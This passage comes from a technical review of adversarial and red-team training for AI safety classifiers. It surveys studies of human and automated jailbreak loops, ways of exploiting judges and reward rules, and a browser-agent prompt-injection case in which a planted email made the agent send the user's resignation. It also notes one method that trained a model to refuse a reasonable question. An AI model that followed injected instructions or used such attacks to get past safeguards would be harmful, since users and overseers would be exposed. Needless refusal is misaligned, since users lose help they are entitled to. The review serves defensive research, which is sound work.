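| Adversarial, all rounds | 0 | 27.4 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

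The original classifier scores 0 on every round because a message entered the adversarial set only if that classifier missed it. For the same reason, the classifier trained on one adversarial round scores 0 on round 2, and the one trained on two rounds scores 0 on round 3. These zeros lower the averages of the earlier classifiers, so the rise from 40.6 to 55.5 to 67.6 exaggerates the progress between rounds.

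The fair comparison is between the classifier trained on three adversarial rounds and the one trained on three ordinary batches, because nobody selected the test messages because they fooled either one. The adversarially trained classifier scored 67.6 on adversarial messages, compared with 41.8 for the other, but it scored lower on ordinary messages, at 83.7 compared with 88.0. The third ordinary batch added only 0.1 points on the adversarial test, which fits the idea that ordinary examples soon repeat what the classifier has already learned.

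The adversarial classifier flags messages more readily than the ordinary one, which the F1 scores don't show. Judging from precision and recall, it wrongly flagged 82 of the 2,700 harmless chat messages in the test (3.0%), while the ordinary one wrongly flagged 26 (1.0%). Some of the adversarial classifier's gain in recall must therefore come from flagging more readily. This could explain much of the gap on the first round's messages, where recall was 86% against 58%. It seems less likely to explain the gap on the third round's messages, where recall was 50% against 8%, though each round's test set has only 100 offensive messages.

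The drop on Wikipedia comments, from 83.3 to 78.0, came entirely from false alarms. Recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 100 comments the classifier correctly flagged, the number it wrongly flagged rose from 17 to 40. A likely cause is that the attackers searched only for offensive messages that got through, never for harmless messages that the classifier blocked, so every failure they supplied pushed it toward flagging more.

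The attackers also changed what they wrote. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. Instead, the attackers used more negation, figurative language, and remarks that are offensive only to someone who knows certain facts about the world. Their average score fell from 4.56 out of five to 2.56 and then 1.6. But it rose to 2.89 when Dinan and colleagues let them attack the final classifier with replies in a conversation, because a reply can be cruel in context without containing anything offensive on its own.

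### Hate speech and label-flipping pairs

In a larger project, *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) trained their first classifier on 11 public datasets with 468,928 entries in total. They also trained 20 annotators, who tried to fool the classifier with hateful text that it would pass and harmless text that it would flag. The annotators wrote about 41,000 entries over four rounds, 54% of them hateful.

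From the second round on, half of the entries were edited copies of the other half, with just enough changed to reverse the correct label. An annotator might replace the group under attack with "the local council", for example. In the second round the annotators also worked from a list of known weaknesses, such as deliberate misspellings and hate phrased as a question.

The share of entries that the current classifier misjudged fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% over the next three rounds, even though the annotators were getting better at fooling it. Vidgen and colleagues also trained classifiers on different data and tested them on each round. The scores below are averages of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text.

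| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Public + round 1 | 88.8 | 66.2 | 67.2 | 63.4 |
| Public + round 1 (repeated 5 times) | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Public + rounds 1 and 2 | 91.1 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 71.6 |
| Public + round 1 (5 times) and round 2 (100 times) | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
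| The same + round 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

The first round's data roughly doubled the score on the first round's test but barely helped on the third and fourth rounds' tests. The second round's data helped on every later test. A classifier trained only on about 8,000 second-round entries scored 11 points higher on the third round's test and 14 points higher on the fourth's than one trained on nearly half a million public entries. A classifier trained only on first-round entries did worse than the public-data one on both tests.

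Both rounds consisted of attempts to fool the current classifier, so that can't explain why one was so much more useful than the other. The second round differed in having label-flipping pairs and a list of weaknesses, and these probably deserve much of the credit. (The later test sets contain such pairs too, which gives the second round's data a head start.)

The repeated entries are a simple test of giving failures more weight. Vidgen and colleagues tried several numbers of repeats and kept whichever worked best on validation data from the latest round. Repeating the first round's entries five times raised the classifier's score on that round's test by 1.4 points but lowered its scores on the last two rounds' tests by 4.3 and 2.6 points. With the second round's entries repeated 100 times, scores on the later tests were 2 to 3 points higher than without repeats. The classifiers also trained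 for slightly different lengths of time, so these small differences are only suggestive. Still, they illustrate the risk that tuning the weights on current attacks may make a classifier worse at the next ones.

On HateCheck, an outside collection of 3,728 short test cases, accuracy rose from 60% for the original classifier to 95% for the last one. The classifier retrained after the first round recognized 91% of the hateful cases but only 67% of the harmless ones, which was worse than the original on harmless text. The last classifier recognized 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones. Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck probes weaknesses similar to those on their second-round list, so it isn't a fully independent test. They also had no control group writing the same number of ordinary entries, so their results show that retraining on carefully checked adversarial data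 can work very well, but not that ordinary data of the same quality would have done worse.

### A randomized trial

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) isolates the effect of adversarial data better than any of the other studies, although its models weren't safety classifiers. They answered questions by marking the right words in a short passage. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that fool a BERT model, questions that fool an ELECTRA model, or simply questions. All three groups saw the same passages and received the same base pay, and the first two earned a bonus for every question the model got wrong.

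Kaushik and colleagues built two adversarial training sets from the questions written against each model. One contained only questions that had fooled the model. The other was a random sample of everything the attackers wrote, including questions the model answered correctly. A third set held ordinary questions. All three sets had the same number of questions for each passage. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from a third model, RoBERTa, after training separately on 11,300 questions of each kind. The adversarial questions in the table were written against BERT.

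| Test set | Failures only | Sample of all adversarial questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial questions, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP, also adversarial | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

Adversarial data helped on test questions written by other attackers, including those in earlier projects, but it did worse than ordinary data on most other tests. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT itself, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside datasets.

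The first two columns are the most direct test of the premise that failures teach a model more than successes. When Kaushik and colleagues trained three models on the questions written against BERT, the failures-only set gave worse results than the mixed sample for every model on all 12 outside datasets. On the earlier adversarial questions, the two sets performed about equally well with RoBERTa. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

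One plausible reason is that the failures covered a narrower range of questions. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so attackers learned to avoid asking for them. Questions beginning with "when" appeared 148 times in the ordinary validation set, 103 in the mixed adversarial one and only 50 among the failures. Another plausible reason is labeling errors, which tend to collect among apparent failures. Validators checked only about a fifth of the questions, so some bad labels presumably survived.

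Combining the new questions with the 23,100 original training questions reduced the disadvantage of adversarial data. RoBERTa trained on the original questions plus the mixed adversarial sample matched or beat RoBERTa trained on the original plus ordinary questions on several outside datasets, but it still did worse on SearchQA and NewsQA.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

The trial used a single round of attacks on models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that this was too short and ran 20 rounds, using only ten paragraphs of text to make that affordable. Crowdworkers wrote sentences that either followed from a paragraph or didn't, and the classifier had to tell which. One group wrote without a classifier, the second tried to fool a fixed classifier, and the third tried to fool one that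 was retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round, and other workers checked every label.

For the main test, researchers wrote about 1,000 sentences on the same ten paragraphs without interacting with a classifier. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After that its benefits leveled off, while the adversarial data kept helping. By round 20, the classifier trained on attacks against the regularly updated version made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the classifier trained on ordinary data. Training on attacks against the unchanging classifier gave a result between these two. Crowdworkers scored 93.2%, so 20 rounds of attacks closed only part of the gap between classifier and human accuracy.

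Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because it took longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues argue that the adversarial sentences were still worth the extra money, since a few of them improved the model more than a large number of ordinary ones. By the end, the adversarial dataset was also more varied, with longer sentences and more distinct word pairs. Kaushik and colleagues saw adversarial data narrow instead. The results probably differ because Wallace and colleagues retrained the model regularly, which stopped each trick from working and forced the attackers to find another.

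The two studies agree more than their main findings suggest. Wallace and colleagues tested their classifiers mainly on new sentences about the paragraphs used in training. They also tested them on two datasets about other texts, which are the tests most similar to the outside datasets in the randomized trial, and found that adversarial data gave no advantage over ordinary data. Neither study found that adversarial data makes a model better in general.

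The studies also differ greatly in how many examples they had per passage. Wallace and colleagues ended up with about 700 sentences for each paragraph, while the BERT training sets in Kaushik and colleagues' randomized trial had about three questions per passage. With so few examples, ordinary questions probably teach more because they show what is typical, and hard cases become useful only after the model has learned the typical ones. Kaushik and colleagues may have stopped while ordinary data still worked better.

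Adversarial data hurt performance on outside tests in the randomized trial but was neutral in the study by Wallace and colleagues. A likely reason is that their classifier had already trained on three large general datasets. In the randomized trial, the gap also narrowed once the models trained on their original questions as well. Wallace and colleagues trained on all the sentences that passed the label check, including those that hadn't fooled the classifier, so their result supports training on attacks in general more than training only on successful ones.

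Which study is the better guide for a safety classifier depends on how many harms the classifier covers. One that screens only for help with chemical weapons could plausibly be trained on hundreds of attacks per topic, as in the 20-round study. A general filter trained on a handful of attacks for each of many harms is closer to the randomized trial.

### The injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, aimed much higher. They wanted a classifier that would essentially never miss. Its job was to read a short story excerpt and a proposed next sentence, and to block the sentence if it introduced an injury to any character. The classifier began with 166,210 labeled examples, mostly from fan fiction, and then went through three kinds of attack:

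- Contractors wrote injurious examples by hand that the classifier scored as safe (1,492 training examples).
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and Ziegler and colleagues kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier (12,514).
- Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed replacements that would lower the score (4,904).

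Each time Ziegler and colleagues added attacks to the training set, they removed an equal number of the original examples, so all four versions of the classifier trained on the same amount of data. Attacks made up about 11% of the final set. They also set each threshold by the same rule, which gave false positive rates of 25% to 28%. Those rates would be too high for a chat service, but a story generator can propose another sentence when one is rejected.

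Retraining made the classifier harder to break. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide (31 to 67 minutes). The final classifier's false positive rate was 24.5%, slightly lower than the original's 25.5%, so stricter flagging doesn't seem to explain the gain. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that retraining hadn't created many new weaknesses.

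On ordinary story text, each version missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. With so few misses to begin with, the test could hardly have detected an improvement, but replacing a tenth of the ordinary data with attacks did no obvious damage.

Redwood Research, the AI safety organization that ran the project, later said that the project "fell well short" of its target and that its own first announcement had been too positive. One researcher took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the final classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury. A reader would find that failure far more alarming than the ambiguous ones that contractors typically submitted.

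The classifier had also barely learned from its adversarial examples. With the threshold at 50%, it labeled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, though most of them described injuries. Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize signs of its contractors' attacks and flagging text with those signs more readily. The doubled time to break the classifier is consistent with that explanation, since the same contractors tested it with the same tools.

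Redwood Research blamed several choices in the training process:

- The contractors' instructions were to push the score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious, which led them to submit borderline cases and left the worst failures out of the training data.
- The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could repeat a trick that worked.
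- The classifier had 304 million parameters, less than a fifth as many as the Sangfor guardrail, and may have been too small to learn the harder examples.

Because of these problems, Redwood Research did not see the project as proof that the approach fails either. The first problem is particularly relevant to failure curricula, because a rule that weights examples only by the classifier's error treats borderline and blatant cases alike. A developer who cares more about blatant failures has to include severity in the weight or in the attackers' instructions.

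### Imitating the first attackers

Human attacks are expensive, so Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, trained a text generator on first-round attacks, used it to write similar ones, and added these to the classifier's training data. The generator was no more capable than the classifier, so any gain had to come from the data and not from a stronger model's knowledge. They tested the classifier on attacks that people had written in later rounds.

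They used an existing three-round dataset of attacks on a classifier for the same three-label sentence-pair task as in the group DRO experiments. After training on nearly 17,000 real attacks from the first round, the classifier got 32.5% of the second round and 29.4% of the third right, no better than random guessing among three labels (about 33%). Adding imitations raised accuracy substantially, to 43.4% and about 40%, but that is still poor.

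The gains on Vidgen and colleagues' hate-speech data were much smaller. Sinha and colleagues measured the probability that the classifier gives a random hateful entry a higher score than a random harmless one. With the better of their two methods, this probability rose from 0.78 to 0.80 on the third round and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the fourth. Both differences are within the margin of error.

TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms, fooled the sentence classifier 94% to 98% of the time. Training on its attacks lowered accuracy on the second round from 32.5% to 27.9% and left accuracy on the third almost unchanged. The imitations fooled the classifier less often but helped more. Across the methods they tried, Sinha and colleagues found that neither a high success rate nor a low rate of labeling errors predicted which attacks would be useful for training. A classifier can learn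 from an example it gets badly wrong, but what it learns may not help against human attackers.

The later attacks in these tests were set in advance and had been written against other classifiers. Sinha and colleagues didn't ask anyone to attack the improved classifier. They also report that its accuracy on the original tasks fell.

### When failures teach more

The premise is best supported for data that people write while trying to fool the current classifier. With equal amounts of data, these examples prepared a classifier better than ordinary ones did for further attacks of the same sort. The evidence is fairly strong, since it comes from offensive messages, question answering and the injury task. The advantage on tests without an attacker is much less certain. It appeared in the 20-round study, but only after about four rounds. In that study, the test covered the same paragraphs as the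 training data, and the classifier already had broad training.

There is little support here for the stronger claim that the failures themselves are the most valuable part of the data. The one direct comparison went against it, and so does the evidence from word-swapping attacks, which were highly successful but useless as training data. A developer who follows this evidence would keep the attackers' unsuccessful attempts, pair attacks with harmless near-copies, check the labels of apparent failures with extra care, and retrain often enough that attackers can't keep reusing the same attacks.

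None of these studies took a fixed pool of attacks, varied only the weight on those the current classifier misses, and compared the results at the same false positive rate. That experiment would test the premise as failure curricula use it. The repeated entries in the hate-speech project come closest, and the extra weight helped in one round and hurt in another.

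## Automated red-team loops

People find good attacks, but the work is slow: contractors who attacked the final injury classifier needed an average of 26 minutes per failure, even with a tool to help them. A program can try thousands of attacks overnight, so developers have good reason to automate the search if they retrain often. The second premise is then critical, because the program has to find failures like those real attackers will exploit.

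An automated loop has five parts. An attacker, usually a language model, writes prompts and sends them to the defended system. A judge, usually another language model, decides which attempts worked. A filter removes attempts that don't belong in the training data, such as duplicates or requests too garbled to use. A store keeps the successes, which also serve as examples for the attacker to imitate. The fifth part is the retraining step already described.

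A fault in any part of the loop can spoil the result. The attacker may keep repeating one attack, or be too weak to find any that work. The judge may count harmless answers as successful attacks. The filter may discard the best-disguised attacks. The store may fill up with one kind of attack, which the attacker then copies. Retraining only on attacks can teach the classifier to block harmless content.

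### The loop behind Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented safety classifiers whose developers ran such a loop. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on successful attacks, but the fix didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from text to code. They therefore started the classifiers from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is permitted (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and what is forbidden (such as acquiring restricted chemicals). A chat model without safety training wrote requests on all these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues then multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. These changes were meant to preserve each example's content,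 so its label stayed the same.

Sharma and colleagues used a red-team loop to generate extra examples. They gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asked it for new attacks. The model outlined a whole conversation in stages before writing out each stage, which made the attacks long and varied. Judge models checked that the reply to each attack was harmful and wasn't a refusal. Successful attacks went into a pool, and samples from it served as examples for the attacker's next attempts.

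Training on every attack in the pool made the classifier block too many harmless prompts. Many attacks counted as successful had never obtained an answer to the forbidden question, so they only added noise. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept an attack only if the reply shared enough information with the answer that a model without safety training gave to the plain question. They also added a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and harmless questions generally made up less than 2% of the training samples.

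Sharma and colleagues also tried a loop to reduce false alarms. They looked for harmless topics that the previous classifier blocked, added them to the permitted list and retrained. False alarms fell in preliminary experiments.

### Tests by people and by programs

Sharma and colleagues tested one version by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and gave them ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards.

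The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. Of the 113 reports they submitted, nine contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, and none contained answers to all ten. When answers had to match the full detail, no report had more than five. This is strong evidence that the system was hard to break, but the system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

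Sharma and colleagues then ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different setups. The prompts succeeded 14% of the time against a safety-trained chat model alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. They succeeded only about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, probably because the participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers.

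The automated test used a different version, trained only to detect requests and information about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues combined published jailbreaks, attacks found in-house and text transformations such as ciphers. They removed prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, and kept 5,681 attempts whose attack methods did not appear in the training data. The guarded system blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points.

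None of the 95% is due to the loop, because Sharma and colleagues left its data out of that version. The loop's harmless questions were so close to the forbidden topics that they made the training data noisier. The 95% is instead evidence for the rules, the synthetic examples and the augmentation. The version that people attacked did include data from the loop. Sharma and colleagues report that this data improved it, but they don't give a figure.

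A small share of the training data could still have had a large effect. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on ordinary examples and 0.1 on examples from the loop. If the loop supplies 2% of the examples, those examples account for 82% of the total cross-entropy loss. Measuring how much the loop contributed would require comparing the same classifier trained with and without the loop's data.

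### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Other developers train the attacker itself with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the judge scores a reply as harmful. An attacker trained this way tends to find a few prompts that work and then write variations on them.

The usual training objective shows why. The attacker maximizes

E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where r(x) is the average reward for prompt x, p is the attacker's distribution over prompts, and p_ref is that of the language model it started from. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far p has moved from p_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best attacker under this objective writes each prompt with a probability of

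p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

In the earlier three-family example, role play succeeded in 60% of attempts, encoding in 20% and translation in 2%. If the attacker starts by using all three equally, every prompt has its family's success rate, and β = 0.1, then the best attacker writes role play 98% of the time, encoding 1.8% and translation 0.3%. These shares are far more lopsided than those under prioritized replay with α = 1. Without the penalty, the best attacker would write only role play.

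In practice the collapse can be worse than the formula implies, because an attacker learns only from the prompts it tries. If it writes three translation prompts in a thousand and each has a 2% chance of success, it will almost never produce a successful one, so it gets hardly any reward that could lead it to a better translation attack.

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) examined two existing remedies. One adds a reward for prompts worded differently from earlier ones. The other uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which trains the attacker to sample prompts in proportion to the formula above rather than only maximize reward. Both produced varied wording but stayed within a few categories of harm. Three sample prompts from the GFlowNet attacker all asked how to find out where a private person lives.

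### Retraining the victim to move the attacker on

Yun and colleagues' own method keeps the attacker from earning reward by repeating old successes. The attacker collects prompts that succeed against a chat model, the "victim". At regular intervals, they train the victim to refuse those prompts, then reset the attacker to its starting parameters so that it doesn't keep returning to the same kind of attack. The default is five rounds. All successful prompts go into one store, and the final safety training uses prompts from every round.

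In the three-family example, retraining changed the success rates to 5%, 20% and 15%. With β = 0.1, the best attacker now writes role play 12% of the time, encoding 55% and translation 33%. The easy attacks disappear first, so the attacker has to look for harder ones, without anyone having ranked the attacks by difficulty. Qi and colleagues likewise generate new attacks against each updated version of their guard.

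To compare methods, Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 prompts from each attacker, trained victims on them and tested those victims against attacks from all the methods. The reinforcement-learning methods used the same number of reward queries. The table gives averages over four victims, all chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Source of training prompts | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| No safety training on attacks | 39.6% |
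| Plain reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with periodic retraining of the victim | 99.7% |

Yun and colleagues tested each of the two GFlowNet attackers against a victim trained on the other's prompts. The new attacker succeeded in 31.28% of attempts, while the plain GFlowNet attacker succeeded in 0.07%. Periodic retraining added about 6% to the running time. Prompts collected from a 1.5-billion-parameter victim also protected nine other models, some of them much larger. These models blocked at least 97% of attacks after training on the new attacker's prompts, and between 56% and 99.7% after training on the plain GFlowNet attacker's prompts.

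With equal numbers of training prompts, this is good evidence that the choice of failures matters. It doesn't show that the attacks resemble those of real attackers, because every attack in the test came from a program. The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, also rewarded the attackers and scored the final test, so the attackers and the trained victims could both have adapted to its mistakes. (The attacker still beat the plain GFlowNet in success rate and variety when a different classifier gave the rewards.)

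Some of the collected prompts are also questionable as training data. One sample from the new method asks whether it is wrong to dislike someone from a different race. A small model might give a terrible answer, but the question is reasonable, and Yun and colleagues train the victim model to refuse it. They tested general ability with school-style tests such as MMLU, which wouldn't reveal this overcaution. The problem would be worse for an input classifier, because labeling the question "harmful" would directly teach it to block the question.

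### Archives that reward variety

Another way to keep an attacker from repeating itself is to reserve a place for each kind of attack. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid with ten categories of harm on one side and ten attack styles on the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. At each step the program does the following:

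1. It picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to aim for, with a preference for cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's category and style.
3. A filter discards the new prompt if it is too similar to the old one.
4. The target model answers, and a judge compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt with the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

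The preference in the first step is the reverse of a failure curriculum, because it directs effort to where the target still resists attacks. A developer can sensibly combine the two by training the classifier on its own errors while the attacker works on cases where its attacks fail.

The filter kept the prompts varied, which the success rate alone does not measure. After 2,000 steps with the filter, 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B. Without it, 99% succeeded, but the program had copied effective prompts into many cells, and a measure of overlap between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

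Samvelyan and colleagues trained the target on 1,200 prompts from 12 archives and tested it on 300 prompts from three others. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they reran the search on the retrained model, the new archive reached a 39% success rate. The model had learned to resist the kinds of prompts the search had already produced, but the search could still find others that worked. The grid also limits the search to categories and styles chosen in advance.

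Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds to help. *FORK* (2026) gives some evidence on this from training an attacker and a guardrail in turns, with four updates each. The attacker's success rate within five attempts, averaged over all its versions, fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the guardrail's first update and to 32.7% after its second. It then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Each later attacker update still raised the success rate against the current guardrail, by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The tests reused the 65 training cases, so they can't show how the guardrail would do on new ones.

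### Attackers that are too weak

An attacker that produces varied attacks is of little use if few of them succeed. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2025) tested several automated attackers on HarmBench. Rainbow Teaming succeeded 71% of the time against Mixtral-8x7B, 18% against Llama-3.1-70B, and never against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper's own system, which selects combinations of published attacks and records which ones worked, reached 96%, 82% and 28% against the same models. A developer who ran only Rainbow Teaming against Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have found no failures to train on and might have concluded that the model was safe.

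Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it needs some successes to learn from. Many recent attackers learn by comparing several attempts at the same goal, so they learn nothing from a goal where every attempt gets the same score. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) deals with this by first training the attacker alone on a curriculum, so that the defender doesn't dominate when the two start training together. Partial credit also helps, such as a small reward for getting past the input classifier even if the chat model then refuses.

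### When the judge is wrong

The most successful reports from Sharma and colleagues' human participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the judge's grading. Some participants rewrote a dangerous question until it was nearly innocent, and others elicited very long answers that earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation was probably the weakest part of the system. Another report appeared to contain answers to all ten questions, but only because a software fault let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Retraining the classifier on that report would not have fixed the software fault.

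An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can learn to exploit loopholes in its reward rule. For example, suppose its task is to get a customer's phone number past a detector of private data. If it leaves the number out, the detector flags nothing, and a reward rule that only checks for flags counts this as a success. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Their system gives no reward unless the attack still contains the required data.

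A judge can also credit an attack for the wrong thing. Suppose the goal is to make a chatbot give a cake recipe that its rules forbid, and the chatbot reveals someone's phone number instead. The leak is a real problem, but it doesn't break the rule under test. Liu and colleagues selected 274 wins that the judge, the language model Opus 4.8, had explained in a suspicious way. One of the researchers checked them by hand and found that none had achieved the intended goal. Because these cases were chosen for being suspicious, they can't be used to estimate how often the judge errs. A separate scoring model correctly rejected 223 of the 274. Liu and colleagues' filter removes near-identical attacks but not repeated goals, so a goal that led to one false win could come up again and lead to another.

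Judges make enough errors on ordinary samples to affect the loop. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three chat models acting as judges had a precision of 81% to 94% and a recall of 6% to 65%. Putting a one-sentence refusal before a harmful response changed these models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. A loop that uses such a judge would miss many real failures, because the attacker would get no reward for them and they would not be added to the store.

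Trying many prompts makes false wins more common than these rates suggest. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, its errors are independent, and the attacker tries 100 prompts per goal, there is a 63% chance of at least one false win even if no prompt works. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that accumulated judge errors may explain part of the reported success of attackers that generate many candidates. In a loop, the false wins enter the store and the attacker imitates them, so the next round contains more.

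Judge errors can also change which attacks a failure curriculum prioritizes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a chat model acting as judge. If judges can disagree about which model is weaker, they can presumably also disagree about which attack family is beating a classifier. The curriculum would then put most of its weight on a different family depending on the judge.

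### Repairing the scorer first

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness in chat-model training. Developers often train a chat model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, training on that prompt makes the chat model less safe.

In ARES, an attacker builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and also writes a harmful and a safe answer. Sometimes the chat model answers safely but the reward model scores the prewritten harmful answer highly, and sometimes the chat model gives a harmful answer that the reward model correctly scores low. In the most serious cases both models fail, so nothing in the training process would correct the error.

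Liang and colleagues first retrain the reward model on the answers that fooled it, mixed with general examples and examples of wrongly refused requests. They then train the chat model, using the retrained reward model to score its answers. The first stage is more relevant to developers of safety classifiers, because a reward model, like a classifier, scores text, and this stage trains it on its own errors.

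The attacker favors components that have worked before. After a success, the weight w of each component involved becomes

w′ = min( w · (1 + 0.2 · s_judge/5 + 0.2 · min(s_RM/40, 1)), 0.15 )

where s_judge is the judge's harm score from 0 to 5 and s_RM is the reward model's score. A component's weight can therefore grow by up to 40% at a time, and the cap of 0.15 keeps any one component from taking over. The program then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

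Liang and colleagues compared this rule with choosing components evenly. For two sets of harmful requests, the table gives the share of the chat model's answers that a judge rated completely safe.

| Training | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 79% | 75% |
| 10,800 general safety examples | 94% | 88% |
| ARES, components chosen evenly | 91% | 88% |
| ARES, successful components favored | 97% | 95% |
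| ARES, favored components, chat model repaired only | 94% | 86% |

The gain over even sampling supports steering the attacker toward current failures. Some of the gain may come from quantity, because the steered attacker should find more failures in the same number of attempts. The last row suggests that repairing the reward model also helped, though that run used a different training set. After the full repair, the share of attacks that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%, and wrong refusals of safe prompts rose from 7% to 10%. Without the examples of wrongly refused requests, wrong refusals rose to 19%.

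ARES still depends on a judge to recognize harmful answers. Three security researchers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all of the "safe" ones and 96% of the "unsafe" ones, which suggests that the judge is reliable in typical cases. The filter is a bigger concern, because an attack enters the data only if ShieldGemma, a safety classifier, flags the prompt as harmful. This removes harmless prompts, but it probably also removes attacks disguised well enough to get past a safety classifier, which are the ones a classifier developer needs most.

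### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI has used such a loop to defend a deployed browser agent, a chat model that reads web pages and clicks and types for the user (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). The threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or email that the agent will read. In OpenAI's example, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the CEO when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

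OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to find such attacks. Before it commits to an attack, the model can send drafts to a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions in response. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who don't see the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". This is effectively a failure curriculum, although it trains the agent itself rather than a classifier. When OpenAI published its post about the method, the loop had already produced a new version of the agent for all Atlas users. The post gives no success rates from before or after the training and no comparison with training that lacked the priority rule, so it is evidence that a developer uses the method but not that the method works.

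OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. It may be ahead of real attackers, or it may be searching where they are unlikely to look. OpenAI says in the post that it can also feed techniques observed in real attacks into the loop for its attacker to imitate. This makes the simulated attacker resemble real ones more directly, but it works only after someone has noticed the real attack.

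## Protection against attack families not seen in training

The third premise in the case for failure curricula is that fixes carry over to attacks the classifier has not seen. In one study, 26% of attacks from unseen families still got past the classifier, while in another only about 0.02% did. Much of this gap arises because the studies define "unseen" differently.

### Five meanings of "unseen"

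Suppose a developer trains a classifier on requests for phishing emails written in Base64. Later attacks can be new to it in five ways:

| Meaning | What the classifier now faces |
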